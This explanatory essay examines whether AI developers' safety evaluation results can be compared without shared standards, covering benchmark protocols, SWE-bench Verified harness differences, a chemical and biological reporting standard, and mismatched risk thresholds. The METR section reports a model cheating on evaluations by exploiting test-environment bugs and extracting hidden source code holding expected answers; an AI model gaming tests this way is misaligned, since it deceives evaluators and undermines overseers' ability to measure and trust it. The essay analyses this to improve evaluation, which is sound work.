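# Whether AI Developers' Safety Findings Can Be Compared Before They Share Evaluation Standards

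## What a comparison between developers needs

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous capabilities and bad behaviour, and many publish some of the results when they release a model. Each company largely chooses its own tests, how to run them and which results to treat as worrying. Readers who want to know whether one company's model is safer than another's, or whether a fault found by one company is common to all, have to rely on reports that were not written for comparison, and only some of the comparisons they draw are valid.

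### Models, tests and reports

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. California's 2025 law SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI legislation, defines it as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. The term covers the test's tasks, procedure and scoring. Researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR explains in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether the model could help someone break into a company's network. Others measure propensity, such as whether the model tends to lie or take actions nobody assigned it when it has the chance. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a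 scoring rule, meant for use on many models. Developers also hire people to attack a model to look for weaknesses (red-teaming), and run trials that compare people working with the model to people working without it.

Readers comparing results also need to know whether each model was tested before or after its developer added safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, distinguishes maximal capability evaluations from safeguard evaluations in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. The first measure the most a model can do, typically before safeguards are added, and the second measure what remains possible afterwards. Two reports could therefore both give a score for "help with biological weapons" even though one score is for a model without safeguards and the other is for the product that customers use.

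Developers publish these results mainly in system cards, the technical reports released with new models, which some developers call model cards or model reports. SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model, and they can include these in a system card. The law leaves it to each of these developers to describe how it defines and assesses its own thresholds, the levels of capability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards.

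Developers mostly test their own models, in large part because they have better access to them. The developer has the model first, including the version without safeguards, and outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, according to an evaluator who spoke to NPR. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model, but an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to a standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted. No law requires developers to give outside evaluators access.

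Developers also tend to keep their tests private. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* gives three reasons for withholding part of a test: the questions may contain hazardous information, developers could game a test whose design they know, and published questions may end up in the training data of later models. These are good reasons, but withholding this material prevents a rival developer from running the same test.

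Two parties seldom report results for the same model on the same benchmark. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiled 101,955 published results on 5,816 models and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. That threshold ignores sampling error, so some of the differences may be due to chance. In this collection, independent reports were more common for safety benchmarks than for other kinds, but only the developer can report results from an in-house evaluation it never shares.

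### Five layers of agreement

A shared standard is an agreement between testing parties on any of five layers: the phenomenon, the tasks, the protocol, the reporting format, and the scale or threshold.

The phenomenon is what a test is meant to detect, such as sycophancy (a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear) or help with weapons. People can use one name for two phenomena. Among the "agent safety" benchmarks that Wang and Han (2026) audited in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, R-Judge has a model judge stored records of an agent's actions, while three others have the model act as the agent. A model could recognize dangerous actions in the records and still take such actions itself. Wang and Han also found that answering "unsafe" to every question on R-Judge earns a score of 0.690, higher than five of 21 real models scored. This is a failure of construct validity, the degree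 to which a test measures the phenomenon it is named after.

Developers who agree on which phenomenon to measure can still choose different tasks to measure it. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that a small Llama model, after further training on mathematics problems, had a much lower harmfulness rate than the original on one set of prompts, SORRY-Bench, but a higher rate on another, BeaverTails-Intent.

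The protocol is how the test is run: the tools, number of attempts, settings, time allowed and scoring rule. It includes the harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools and feeds it the tasks, and elicitation, which is the testers' effort to get the model's best performance. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe a virology test that OpenAI ran with one correct answer per question. Its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which made the test, later used a slightly different question set and asked for all the correct answers to each question. This time o3 scored higher, with 44% against 35% for o1.

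The protocol also includes the judge, the person or model that scores another model's answers. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) decomposed the variance in one safety benchmark, AILuminate, and found that the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of it.

A reporting format determines which details readers see. Three system cards from spring 2025 all included some version of the virology test. Reed and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's card gave margins of error but no scores for human experts, while the cards from OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no margins of error. None of the three cards fully described elicitation for any of its chemical and biological benchmarks, so readers could not check whether the protocols matched.

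The last layer is the scale used to express a result, or the threshold at which a result requires action. Two developers could run the same virology test, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model needs stronger safeguards.

Developers can agree on one layer without agreeing on the others. For example, two developers who report results on a benchmark of the same name have agreed at most on the tasks.

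### Four kinds of comparison

How much agreement a reader needs depends on the question.

Ranking models on one test is the least demanding numerical comparison. If two models answer the same questions under the same protocol, a strict judge may raise both failure rates without changing which model ranks higher. A ranking also doesn't require agreement on what failure rate would be dangerous.

Comparing absolute levels requires more than comparing rankings, because a shift that affects every model's score equally leaves the ranking unchanged but changes the levels. Whether a model performs above human experts, or above a developer's threshold, depends on how hard the test was. For example, Reed and colleagues note in their chart of Google's results that the human experts took the harder, many-answer form of the virology test, while the model took the easier one.

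Readers who set two system cards side by side are comparing results from different tests. This requires some way to connect the tests, usually a group of models that took both. Using those models to place the results on one scale is called linking, and it is unreliable with too few models. Wang and Han saw an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and another benchmark, AgentHarm, with seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 (+0.02).

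Developers may not need a common scale to establish whether a behaviour seen in one developer's model also appears in another's, because this is close to a yes-or-no question. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares Anthropic's card for these two 2026 models with cards from OpenAI and Google. It notes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection (malicious instructions slipped into the model's input), and that comparable safety regressions appear in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Both developers do need to be describing the same phenomenon. One clear instance is enough to show that a behaviour exists, but how much a report of finding nothing shows depends on how well the developer searched.

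### What a score is made of

The trouble with setting two system cards side by side can be stated exactly. Statisticians split a score into parts. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on benchmarks that language models grade, uses a detailed version with separate terms for the system, the test question, the judge and their combinations. A simpler version is enough here, with every part measured as a departure from the overall average:

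score = model effect + test effect + interaction + noise

The model effect is how far a model sits above or below other models across all the tests. The test effect is how harsh a test is across all the models. The interaction is any effect specific to one model on one test, and noise is the variation between repeated runs of the same test on the same model.

If developers A and B each run only their own test on their own model, the difference between their scores combines the difference between the models, the difference between the tests, any difference in how each model interacts with its test, and noise. A reader can't separate these from a single number, and more trials would reduce only the noise.

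Comparing scores from different evaluations can be badly misleading. In an invented example, developers A and B each test their own model on their own evaluation and report the share of trials in which it does something harmful. A publishes 10% and B publishes 20%, so A's model looks safer. Someone then runs each model on the other developer's evaluation.

| | A's test | B's test |
|---|---|---|
| A's model | 10% (published) | 30% |
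| B's model | 5% | 20% (published) |

B's model is safer on both tests. A's model scores 20% on average, 7.5 points worse than B's 12.5%. But B's test is much harsher, with an average score of 25% compared with 7.5% on A's test, a difference of 17.5 points. Subtracting 17.5 from 7.5 gives −10, which is A's apparent 10-point lead.

The published pair could equally have come from the opposite situation. If B's model had scored 25% on A's test and A's model 8% on B's test, A's model would have been safer on both. A reader can't tell from the 10% and the 20% alone which situation is real. Running every test on every model, which is called a crossed design, fills in the whole table and lets an analyst separate the model effect from the test effect.

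Such mixed comparisons are common outside safety testing. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, sampled 40 technical reports on openly released language models and found that 22 took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, while eight reran the rival models under one setup. Language models coded the reports, and no human had checked the coding. Türkoğlu points out that when a report does not mark which scores it copied, a difference in scores may come from the models, the evaluation procedures or both.

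### When a model suits its maker's test

In the table above, each model does 1.25 points better on its own maker's test than the model and test effects alone would predict. This difference is the interaction, and there are ordinary reasons to expect one. Developers test a model, fix what they find and test again before release. If the same test guides the fixes and supplies the published score, the model will probably improve more on that test than on another developer's, even if nobody intends to cheat. The forum post *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* also raises the possibility that a model works best with the particular tools or harness its developer used in training.

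A small interaction between model and test complicates the comparison slightly, but a large one changes what a reader can conclude. Suppose A's model still scores 10% on A's test and B's model still scores 20% on B's, but A's model scores 40% on B's test and B's model scores 30% on A's. Each model is then safer on its own developer's test, and both average 25%, so a reader can't say which is safer without deciding which test matters.

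Real models do swap places like this. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) gave two small models a set of multiple-choice science questions. Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained only the question, but Qwen led by 16.6 points when the prompt first showed two solved examples. Averaging the two settings put Qwen ahead by 6.4 points and hid the reversal. Li and Ni found 16 such reversals across four benchmarks, and averaging produced a single winner in 15 of them. These were capability tests on small models, and the reversals came from changing the protocol, not from switching to another developer's test, so the size of the effect may differ in safety evaluations of frontier models. At least part of the cause was how the examples were formatted, since Llama's drop in score disappeared when the researchers presented them as earlier turns of a conversation.

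Even in a complete table, one run per cell is not enough to tell whether a surprising score is a real interaction or noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* therefore uses three runs per combination.

### Two versions of the claim

Few people dispute that standards are lacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systematic evaluations of AI agents' reliability as limited and unstandardised. People disagree about what this lack of standards implies, and two claims about it are easy to confuse.

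The strong claim is that developers' findings cannot be validly compared until the developers share standards. On this view the findings are incommensurable, a word the historian of science Thomas Kuhn made famous, meaning that they have no common measure or that their terms do not fully translate into each other. The forum post on the evaluations ecosystem comes close to this position. It says that the numbers people cite side by side "are rarely comparable due to inconsistent methodologies", and it calls for third parties to run the tests under a standardised method. But "rarely" leaves room for some valid comparisons, and the post would also let a company have its model tested with its own tools as long as the auditor reports the standardised result too.

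The weak claim is that single comparisons can succeed without shared standards, but do not add up to cumulative knowledge, in which later findings correct and extend earlier ones. The table gives this claim some support. Two developers with one model and one test each need four combinations, five developers need 25, and every new model adds another row. If nobody reruns the old models when the tests change, each comparison goes out of date along with the models in it. Linking partly solves this problem because it does not require every cell to be filled, but it does require some models in common.

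A single sound comparison made without standards agreed beforehand would refute the strong claim. An obvious candidate is the 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. The weak claim is about what happens to a field over years, so the better evidence about it comes from sciences that long lacked agreed measures.

In the invented example, A published its 10% before anyone had agreed on anything. That figure became comparable later, when someone ran A's test on B's model. Doing so took access to the model and the test, but the two developers did not have to agree beforehand on which test was the right one. A defender of the strong claim could reply that anyone who runs A's test on B's model has adopted A's tasks and protocol, and so has a shared standard after all. Any comparison does need something in common, but if a standard adopted after A published its result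 counts as "prior", the word loses most of its meaning.

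## The same benchmark run under different protocols

Results on a public benchmark should be easy to compare, because developers can all run their models on the same tasks without handing over private tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in 2024 with the creators of the original SWE-bench, and it became standard in announcements of new models. It also had some influence on safety decisions. In its system card for o3-mini, OpenAI gave the model's SWE-bench result as the reason for rating its autonomy risk "Medium".

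Each task comes from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code. Hidden tests check that the change solves the problem and that the rest of the program still works. The model passes a task only if its change passes every test.

### How developers ran SWE-bench Verified

The tasks were public, but each developer chose which of them to count, which tools to give the model and how many attempts to average.

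| Model | Tasks counted | How the developer ran them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 477 | OpenAI's own file-editing tools, average of 4 tries; also a public harness called Agentless |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 477 | An extra prompt telling the model to check its solutions thoroughly |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Command line, file editor and a planning tool |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.1 | 500 | Command line and file editor only, extended reasoning off |
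| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | Apparently the same set-up, average of 5 trials |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | Reasoning on, average of 25 trials |
| Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview | 500 | Maximum reasoning effort, average of 5 trials |
| Google Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | Command line, file tool and a tool for submitting answers, average of 10 trials |

Google published few details of its method for the earlier Gemini 2.5.

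Developers left out tasks that they could not run reliably on their own computers. OpenAI left out 23 for this reason. The *SWE-bench Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests models after release, gives typical causes, such as tests that need network access. Epoch AI itself uses 484 tasks.

Readers rarely saw these differences. When Anthropic released Opus 4.1 in August 2025, Maginative's *Anthropic Drops Claude Opus 4.1, Beats OpenAI's o3* ranked Opus 4.1's 74.5% above o3's 69.1% as if both scores covered the same tasks. Anthropic had counted 500 tasks and OpenAI 477. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) mentions this difference in its appendix.

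### How much the missing tasks matter

The effect of leaving out 23 tasks has a strict limit, which a reader can work out:

score on all 500 = (477 × reported score + 23 × score on the missing tasks) / 500

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 70% of 477 tasks, or about 334, from a benchmark of 500. The model's score on the full set would be 66.8% if it failed all 23 missing tasks and 71.4% if it solved them all, a range of 4.6 points. OpenAI calculated the lower figure for GPT-4.1, whose score falls from 54.6% to 52.1% if the missing tasks count as failures.

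The formula gives o3 a range of 65.9% to 70.5%. Opus 4.1 scored 74.5%, which is above that whole range, so the missing tasks can't explain Anthropic's lead. Smaller leads are less certain. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unveils Coding-Focused GPT-4.1 While Phasing Out GPT-4.5* put Gemini 2.5 Pro at 63.8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 62.3% "on the same software engineering benchmark". Claude's run was missing 11 tasks worth 2.2 points, which is more than the 1.5-point gap between the two models.

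These limits are worst cases, and the real effect is probably much smaller. Epoch AI's 16 missing tasks could shift a score by up to 3.2 points, but when Epoch AI recalculated GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard without them, it fell from 59.9% to 59.8%. At least one model had already solved 11 of the 16.

### How much the harness matters

Differences in the harness have no such limit and can change scores far more. OpenAI's card for o3-mini reports 61% with the company's internal tools and 39% with Agentless. The two runs used slightly different versions of the model and handled failed attempts differently, so the harness may not account for all 22 points, but even part of that gap would exceed the largest effect the missing tasks could have.

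The same card includes a comparison whose result depends on the harness. With Agentless, OpenAI's older o1 model scored 48%, nine points above o3-mini. OpenAI described o3-mini with tools as the best performer and o1 as the next best, although o1 had not been run with those tools. Even within one company's report, a reader could mistake a difference between harnesses for a difference between models.

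A change of protocol can also help one model and not another. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt that stressed verifying solutions, but noted that the same prompt did not help o3. Applying the same correction to every model could not remove this interaction, which the previous section described. After Epoch AI overhauled its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026, its own scores rose so much that its default chart now leaves out earlier results.

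Turning reasoning on for Opus 4.6 affects comparability more than Anthropic's switches between 5 and 25 trials. Reasoning changes what the model can do on each attempt, while the number of trials affects only the noise in the results.

### Faults in the tasks themselves

Even with identical protocols, developers would still have been using a faulty set of tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks in this way, so the total may be higher.

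The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one case, the hidden tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentioned, so a programmer who fixed the bug but gave the function another name would fail. Another 18.8% of the audited tasks had tests for features not specified in the description.

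These faults may not affect every model equally, because a model trained on the original fix may have learned the function's name. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and the model's reasoning on one of them included details from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about the tasks: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Scores on the faulty tasks therefore depend partly on what each developer's training data contained, which no protocol for running the test can equalise.

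High scores became hard to interpret for the same reason. A model that solved every task except the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%. Claude Mythos Preview's published score of 93.9% implies that it passed at least 50 or so of those 82, whether by inference, memory or luck.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same, recommending the newer SWE-bench Pro instead. It has since estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken too.

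### A reporting standard for chemical and biological tests

Safety benchmarks have the same weaknesses, and readers usually know less about them because many of the questions are secret. One response is to standardise what developers disclose but let them choose the tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a 28-item reporting standard, divided into six groups, for benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

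| Group | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 items) | The capability and threat that the test concerns; the scores that would rule a dangerous capability in or out; an example question with an answer |
| Construction and grading (9) | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring method; how the answer key came about and who checked it. For human graders: who they were, how they graded and how far they agreed. For a model as grader: which model, how it graded and whether anyone checked it against people or another grader |
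| Elicitation (3) | The exact version of the model; the safeguards active during the test; the techniques used to get the model's best performance |
| Performance (3) | Summary scores such as the mean or maximum; the margin of error and number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline (5) | For a human comparison: who took part, how they scored and how testers got their best performance. Otherwise: why there is no human comparison, and what the reader can use instead |
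| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion and the evidence for it; the results that would have overturned it; predictions for the near future; the time allowed for studying results before release; any notable disagreements |

Most items earn half a point for meeting a minimum requirement and one point for meeting the full requirement. For the item on question numbers, the minimum is to state how many questions the model answered. If the developer used only part of a longer test, full credit also requires stating the original test's length and explaining how the developer chose the subset. Under the item on answer format, developers should say when they have departed from the method that the test's designers recommend. A SWE-bench report that followed these rules would have clearly stated that it used 477 tasks and why.

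Developers may withhold hazardous details without losing credit if they share them with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, which then vouches for them in the report. Information that appears only in another document gets no credit, because McCaslin and colleagues wanted readers to have all the evidence in one place.

Reed and colleagues scored three reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM standard: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the three researchers are also lead or corresponding authors on the STREAM paper. All three reports came out before STREAM existed, so the scores describe the developers' reporting habits rather than their compliance with the standard. For 16 of the 23 items in the summary, at least one report met the item partly or fully, but individual tests met a smaller share. OpenAI's best-documented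 test met 11 of 20 applicable items at least in part, Anthropic's met 11 of 23 and Google's met 5 of 19.

Besides their margins of error and expert scores, the reports differed in how much they explained about their tests. OpenAI stated clearly that it had changed ProtocolQA, a laboratory test, from multiple choice to open-ended questions, but it was less explicit about what its choice of format meant for the virology test. Anthropic reported a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons without giving an example, so readers couldn't tell whether a good score required recalling facts or planning a procedure.

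All three reports lacked the same seven items. Their accounts of elicitation were incomplete, and they included no example questions and no concrete description of the results that would have led the developer to a different conclusion. The missing detail about elicitation matters most for comparison, because a low score may mean only that the testers didn't try hard enough.

Scoring the reports took judgement, and Reed and colleagues expected reasonable people to disagree with some of their scores. They also thought reporting had become more detailed over time and recommended repeating the exercise on newer models. Nobody seems to have published a repeat for the 2026 system cards, so current reports may not omit the same items.

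### One evaluator, three answers

Protocols can also differ within a single organization. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results by changing only how it scored cheating, with the same model, tasks and harness.

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Some of Sol's successes came from cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same type of harness.

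| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding those attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

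The results are hard to compare partly because a test of capability also measures a propensity, the model's tendency to cheat. METR suspects that its prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, so another evaluator could get a different figure even with the same scoring rule.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported that, under the usual rule, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Sol's 270-hour figure can't be compared with METR's standard figures for the other models, because those count cheating as failure. A fair comparison would require rescoring the other models under the new rule. METR did not treat any of Sol's three numbers as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

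### Whether each model should use its own harness

Some people object to a standard set-up because developers train models to work with particular tools, so a common harness may measure how well a model works with unfamiliar ones. This would be a serious error when testing for dangerous capabilities, because a model that looks weak in the standard harness could be much more capable in the product people use, or with better tools built by an attacker. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, its own coding harness, for outside assessors.

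The objection is a good one for measuring how much a model can do, but it is much weaker for comparing two models, because a developer that puts more work into its harness will get a higher score from the same model. Anthropic has noted that outside developers greatly improved results on SWE-bench by optimising the software around a model. If every company uses its own harness, the scores compare combinations of model and software. Such scores are useful to a customer choosing between finished products, but they don't separate the model's contribution from the software's.

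Reporting a standard score alongside one from the developer's own set-up, as proposed earlier, addresses both questions. A developer could publish both scores itself, without an outside auditor. Epoch AI already does something close to this. Its ordinary harness includes editing tools in the styles of both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it also publishes some results from the companies' own coding products, Claude Code and Codex.

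The o3-mini card reports a score of 39% with Agentless and 61% with better tools. The first score alone would suggest that o3-mini is weaker than o1, while the second would suggest that it is stronger. Reporting both shows that o3-mini gains a great deal from better tools, but nobody has checked whether o1 would gain as much. Testing both models under both set-ups would settle that. The two set-ups might still rank the models differently, and the standard harness still wouldn't be neutral, since any choice of tools may suit some models more than others. For a decision about danger, the higher of a model's two scores is more relevant because it is better evidence of what the model can do.

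### What full reporting can repair

Disclosure lets readers correct for some differences between protocols. Once OpenAI had said that it left out 23 tasks, anyone could calculate the possible range of o3's score with those tasks included and see that Opus 4.1's lead didn't depend on the omission, even though the companies had not agreed on which tasks to count. Disclosure also lets readers recognize when to give up on a comparison, as with two scores from harnesses that have nothing in common.

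But describing one protocol doesn't show how a model would score under another. Knowing that Anthropic turned reasoning off for Opus 4.1 doesn't tell a reader what the model would have scored with reasoning on. METR disclosed all three ways of scoring Sol, but the uncertainty remained. Good reporting also doesn't make a test valid. McCaslin and colleagues say that a developer could follow STREAM in full and still report a highly flawed evaluation.

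In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare the new safety scores with those in earlier system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets have changed. It therefore includes new scores for an earlier production model in the same table. Readers need these scores to see whether safety has improved, since a list of the changes would explain only why the old scores no longer match.

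## Risk thresholds that developers define differently

Developers also publish conclusions about how dangerous a model's abilities are, usually as a level, such as "High" or "CB-1", that each company defines for itself. In September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity. The same month, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A reader has to know what these labels mean before asking which model is more dangerous.

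### Three sets of definitions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of danger it tracks. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. A model is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could be connected to laboratory equipment and produce a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish with nobody involved.

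In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A model is Critical if, with the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

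Anthropic defines its levels in its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, a model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and Anthropic has changed its definition. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier definition covered models that could assist moderately resourced teams backed by experts. The model must now be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

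Anthropic called the change a clarification. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that it makes the threshold strictly harder to reach, and he disputes the assumption that scarce expertise is the only bottleneck that matters. He seems right that the new test is harder to meet. A model that saved an expert team months of work without replacing any of the experts could meet the old definition and fail the new one. Anthropic's "not CB-2" findings from before and after the change therefore don't mean quite the same thing.

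Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from version 3.0 of the company's framework. A model reaches this level if, in a set of reference scenarios, it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm depends on both the chance of an attack and its size, so a small increase in the chance of an enormous attack could be enough. The first cyber level in that version uses the same pattern for high-impact cyberattacks.

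### A translation table

The two tables below break each definition into its parts. "No counterpart" marks a part that other developers specify but the developer in question does not. The last column gives the main evidence behind the September 2026 findings, or the developer's usual method if there was no finding.

**Biology and chemistry**

| Level | Who gets help | To do what | Compared with what | Evidence |
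|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | People with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known threat | Tools of 2021 | Four tests of laboratory troubleshooting |
| OpenAI Critical, first route | An expert | Develop a highly dangerous new threat | No counterpart | Four tests of predicting experimental results |
| OpenAI Critical, second route | Nobody, since the model works alone | Produce a regulated or new biological threat | No counterpart | The same four tests |
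| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Make or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | No counterpart | A portfolio of evaluations |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Anyone who lacks top specialists | Develop a novel weapon from start to finish | World-leading human specialists | The same portfolio, with attention to the model's failures |
| Google DeepMind uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional severe harm | A world without generative AI | Early-warning tests |

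**Cybersecurity**

| Level | Who gets help | To do what | Compared with what | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | No counterpart | Attack reasonably protected targets, or find and exploit flaws, at scale | Existing bottlenecks | Older tests that OpenAI has since retired |
| OpenAI Critical | Nobody, since the model works alone | Exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or attack such targets in new ways | No counterpart | Benchmarks, supervised attacks on real software, outside tests |
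| Anthropic | No counterpart | No counterpart | No counterpart | Cyber tests reported without a level |
| Google DeepMind uplift level 1 | No counterpart | Cause additional severe harm through high-impact attacks | Expected harm without that help | Early-warning tests |

OpenAI's High level in biology and Anthropic's CB-1 are the closest match. Both concern people with modest training and known kinds of weapon, but CB-1 also requires that the model help with deployment and that the harm could be catastrophic. A model that reached CB-1 would therefore very probably reach High, unless it could only help people obtain a finished weapon. A model could reach High without reaching CB-1, for example by helping a novice make a toxin but not spread it.

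The upper levels match less well, and most of the mismatch is visible once the definitions are broken into parts. Anthropic defines CB-2 by the human expertise that the model can replace, while OpenAI's second route to Critical is about automation and covers existing regulated threats. A model that ran a laboratory unaided to make a known pathogen could be Critical at OpenAI without being CB-2 at Anthropic.

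Developers can use the same label for different levels of risk. Microsoft's framework, like OpenAI's, has levels named High and Critical. METR quotes Microsoft's framework as rating a model Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known weapon, but OpenAI would rate a similar ability High. Developers also label skill levels differently. Microsoft gives a science education as an example of a "medium-skilled" actor's background, while Anthropic gives a science degree as an example of a "basic" background.

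A single company can also describe the same risk in two ways. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes cyber risk partly in terms of lower barriers to entry for attackers, which is closer to Google DeepMind's approach than to OpenAI's own Critical level.

### Labels adopted as a precaution

A developer may apply a level because it has shown that a model reaches it, or because it can't rule that out. OpenAI has applied levels for both reasons. In December 2025, it said it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. The company paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet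 stricter security requirements. It did not say that Astra met the threshold until September 1, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI's biological rating for GPT-6 Astra is still precautionary. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with human experts on four tests of laboratory knowledge.

| Test | Expert score used as threshold | Astra's score | Astra's score if refusals count as successes |
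|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as successes because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. Astra passes three of the four thresholds under this rule and two without it. OpenAI is considering retiring the last two tests because models may have become too good for them to be informative. The other two tests give conflicting results. These results are a reasonable basis for caution, but weak evidence that Astra would help a novice make a weapon. OpenAI notes that laboratory trials might change the conclusion.

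The evidence for Critical in cybersecurity is much more direct. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a browser and an operating-system kernel, both widely used and well protected, and asked it to break into them. The experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

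The rating still took some judgement, because OpenAI's definition requires "many" critical systems and flaws of every severity. In tests by Irregular, a security company that also evaluated Astra, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Astra's successful attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The two testers may have meant different things by "hardened" or given the model different amounts of time. Either way, another company could have concluded from the same results that Astra was close to the threshold but had not crossed it.

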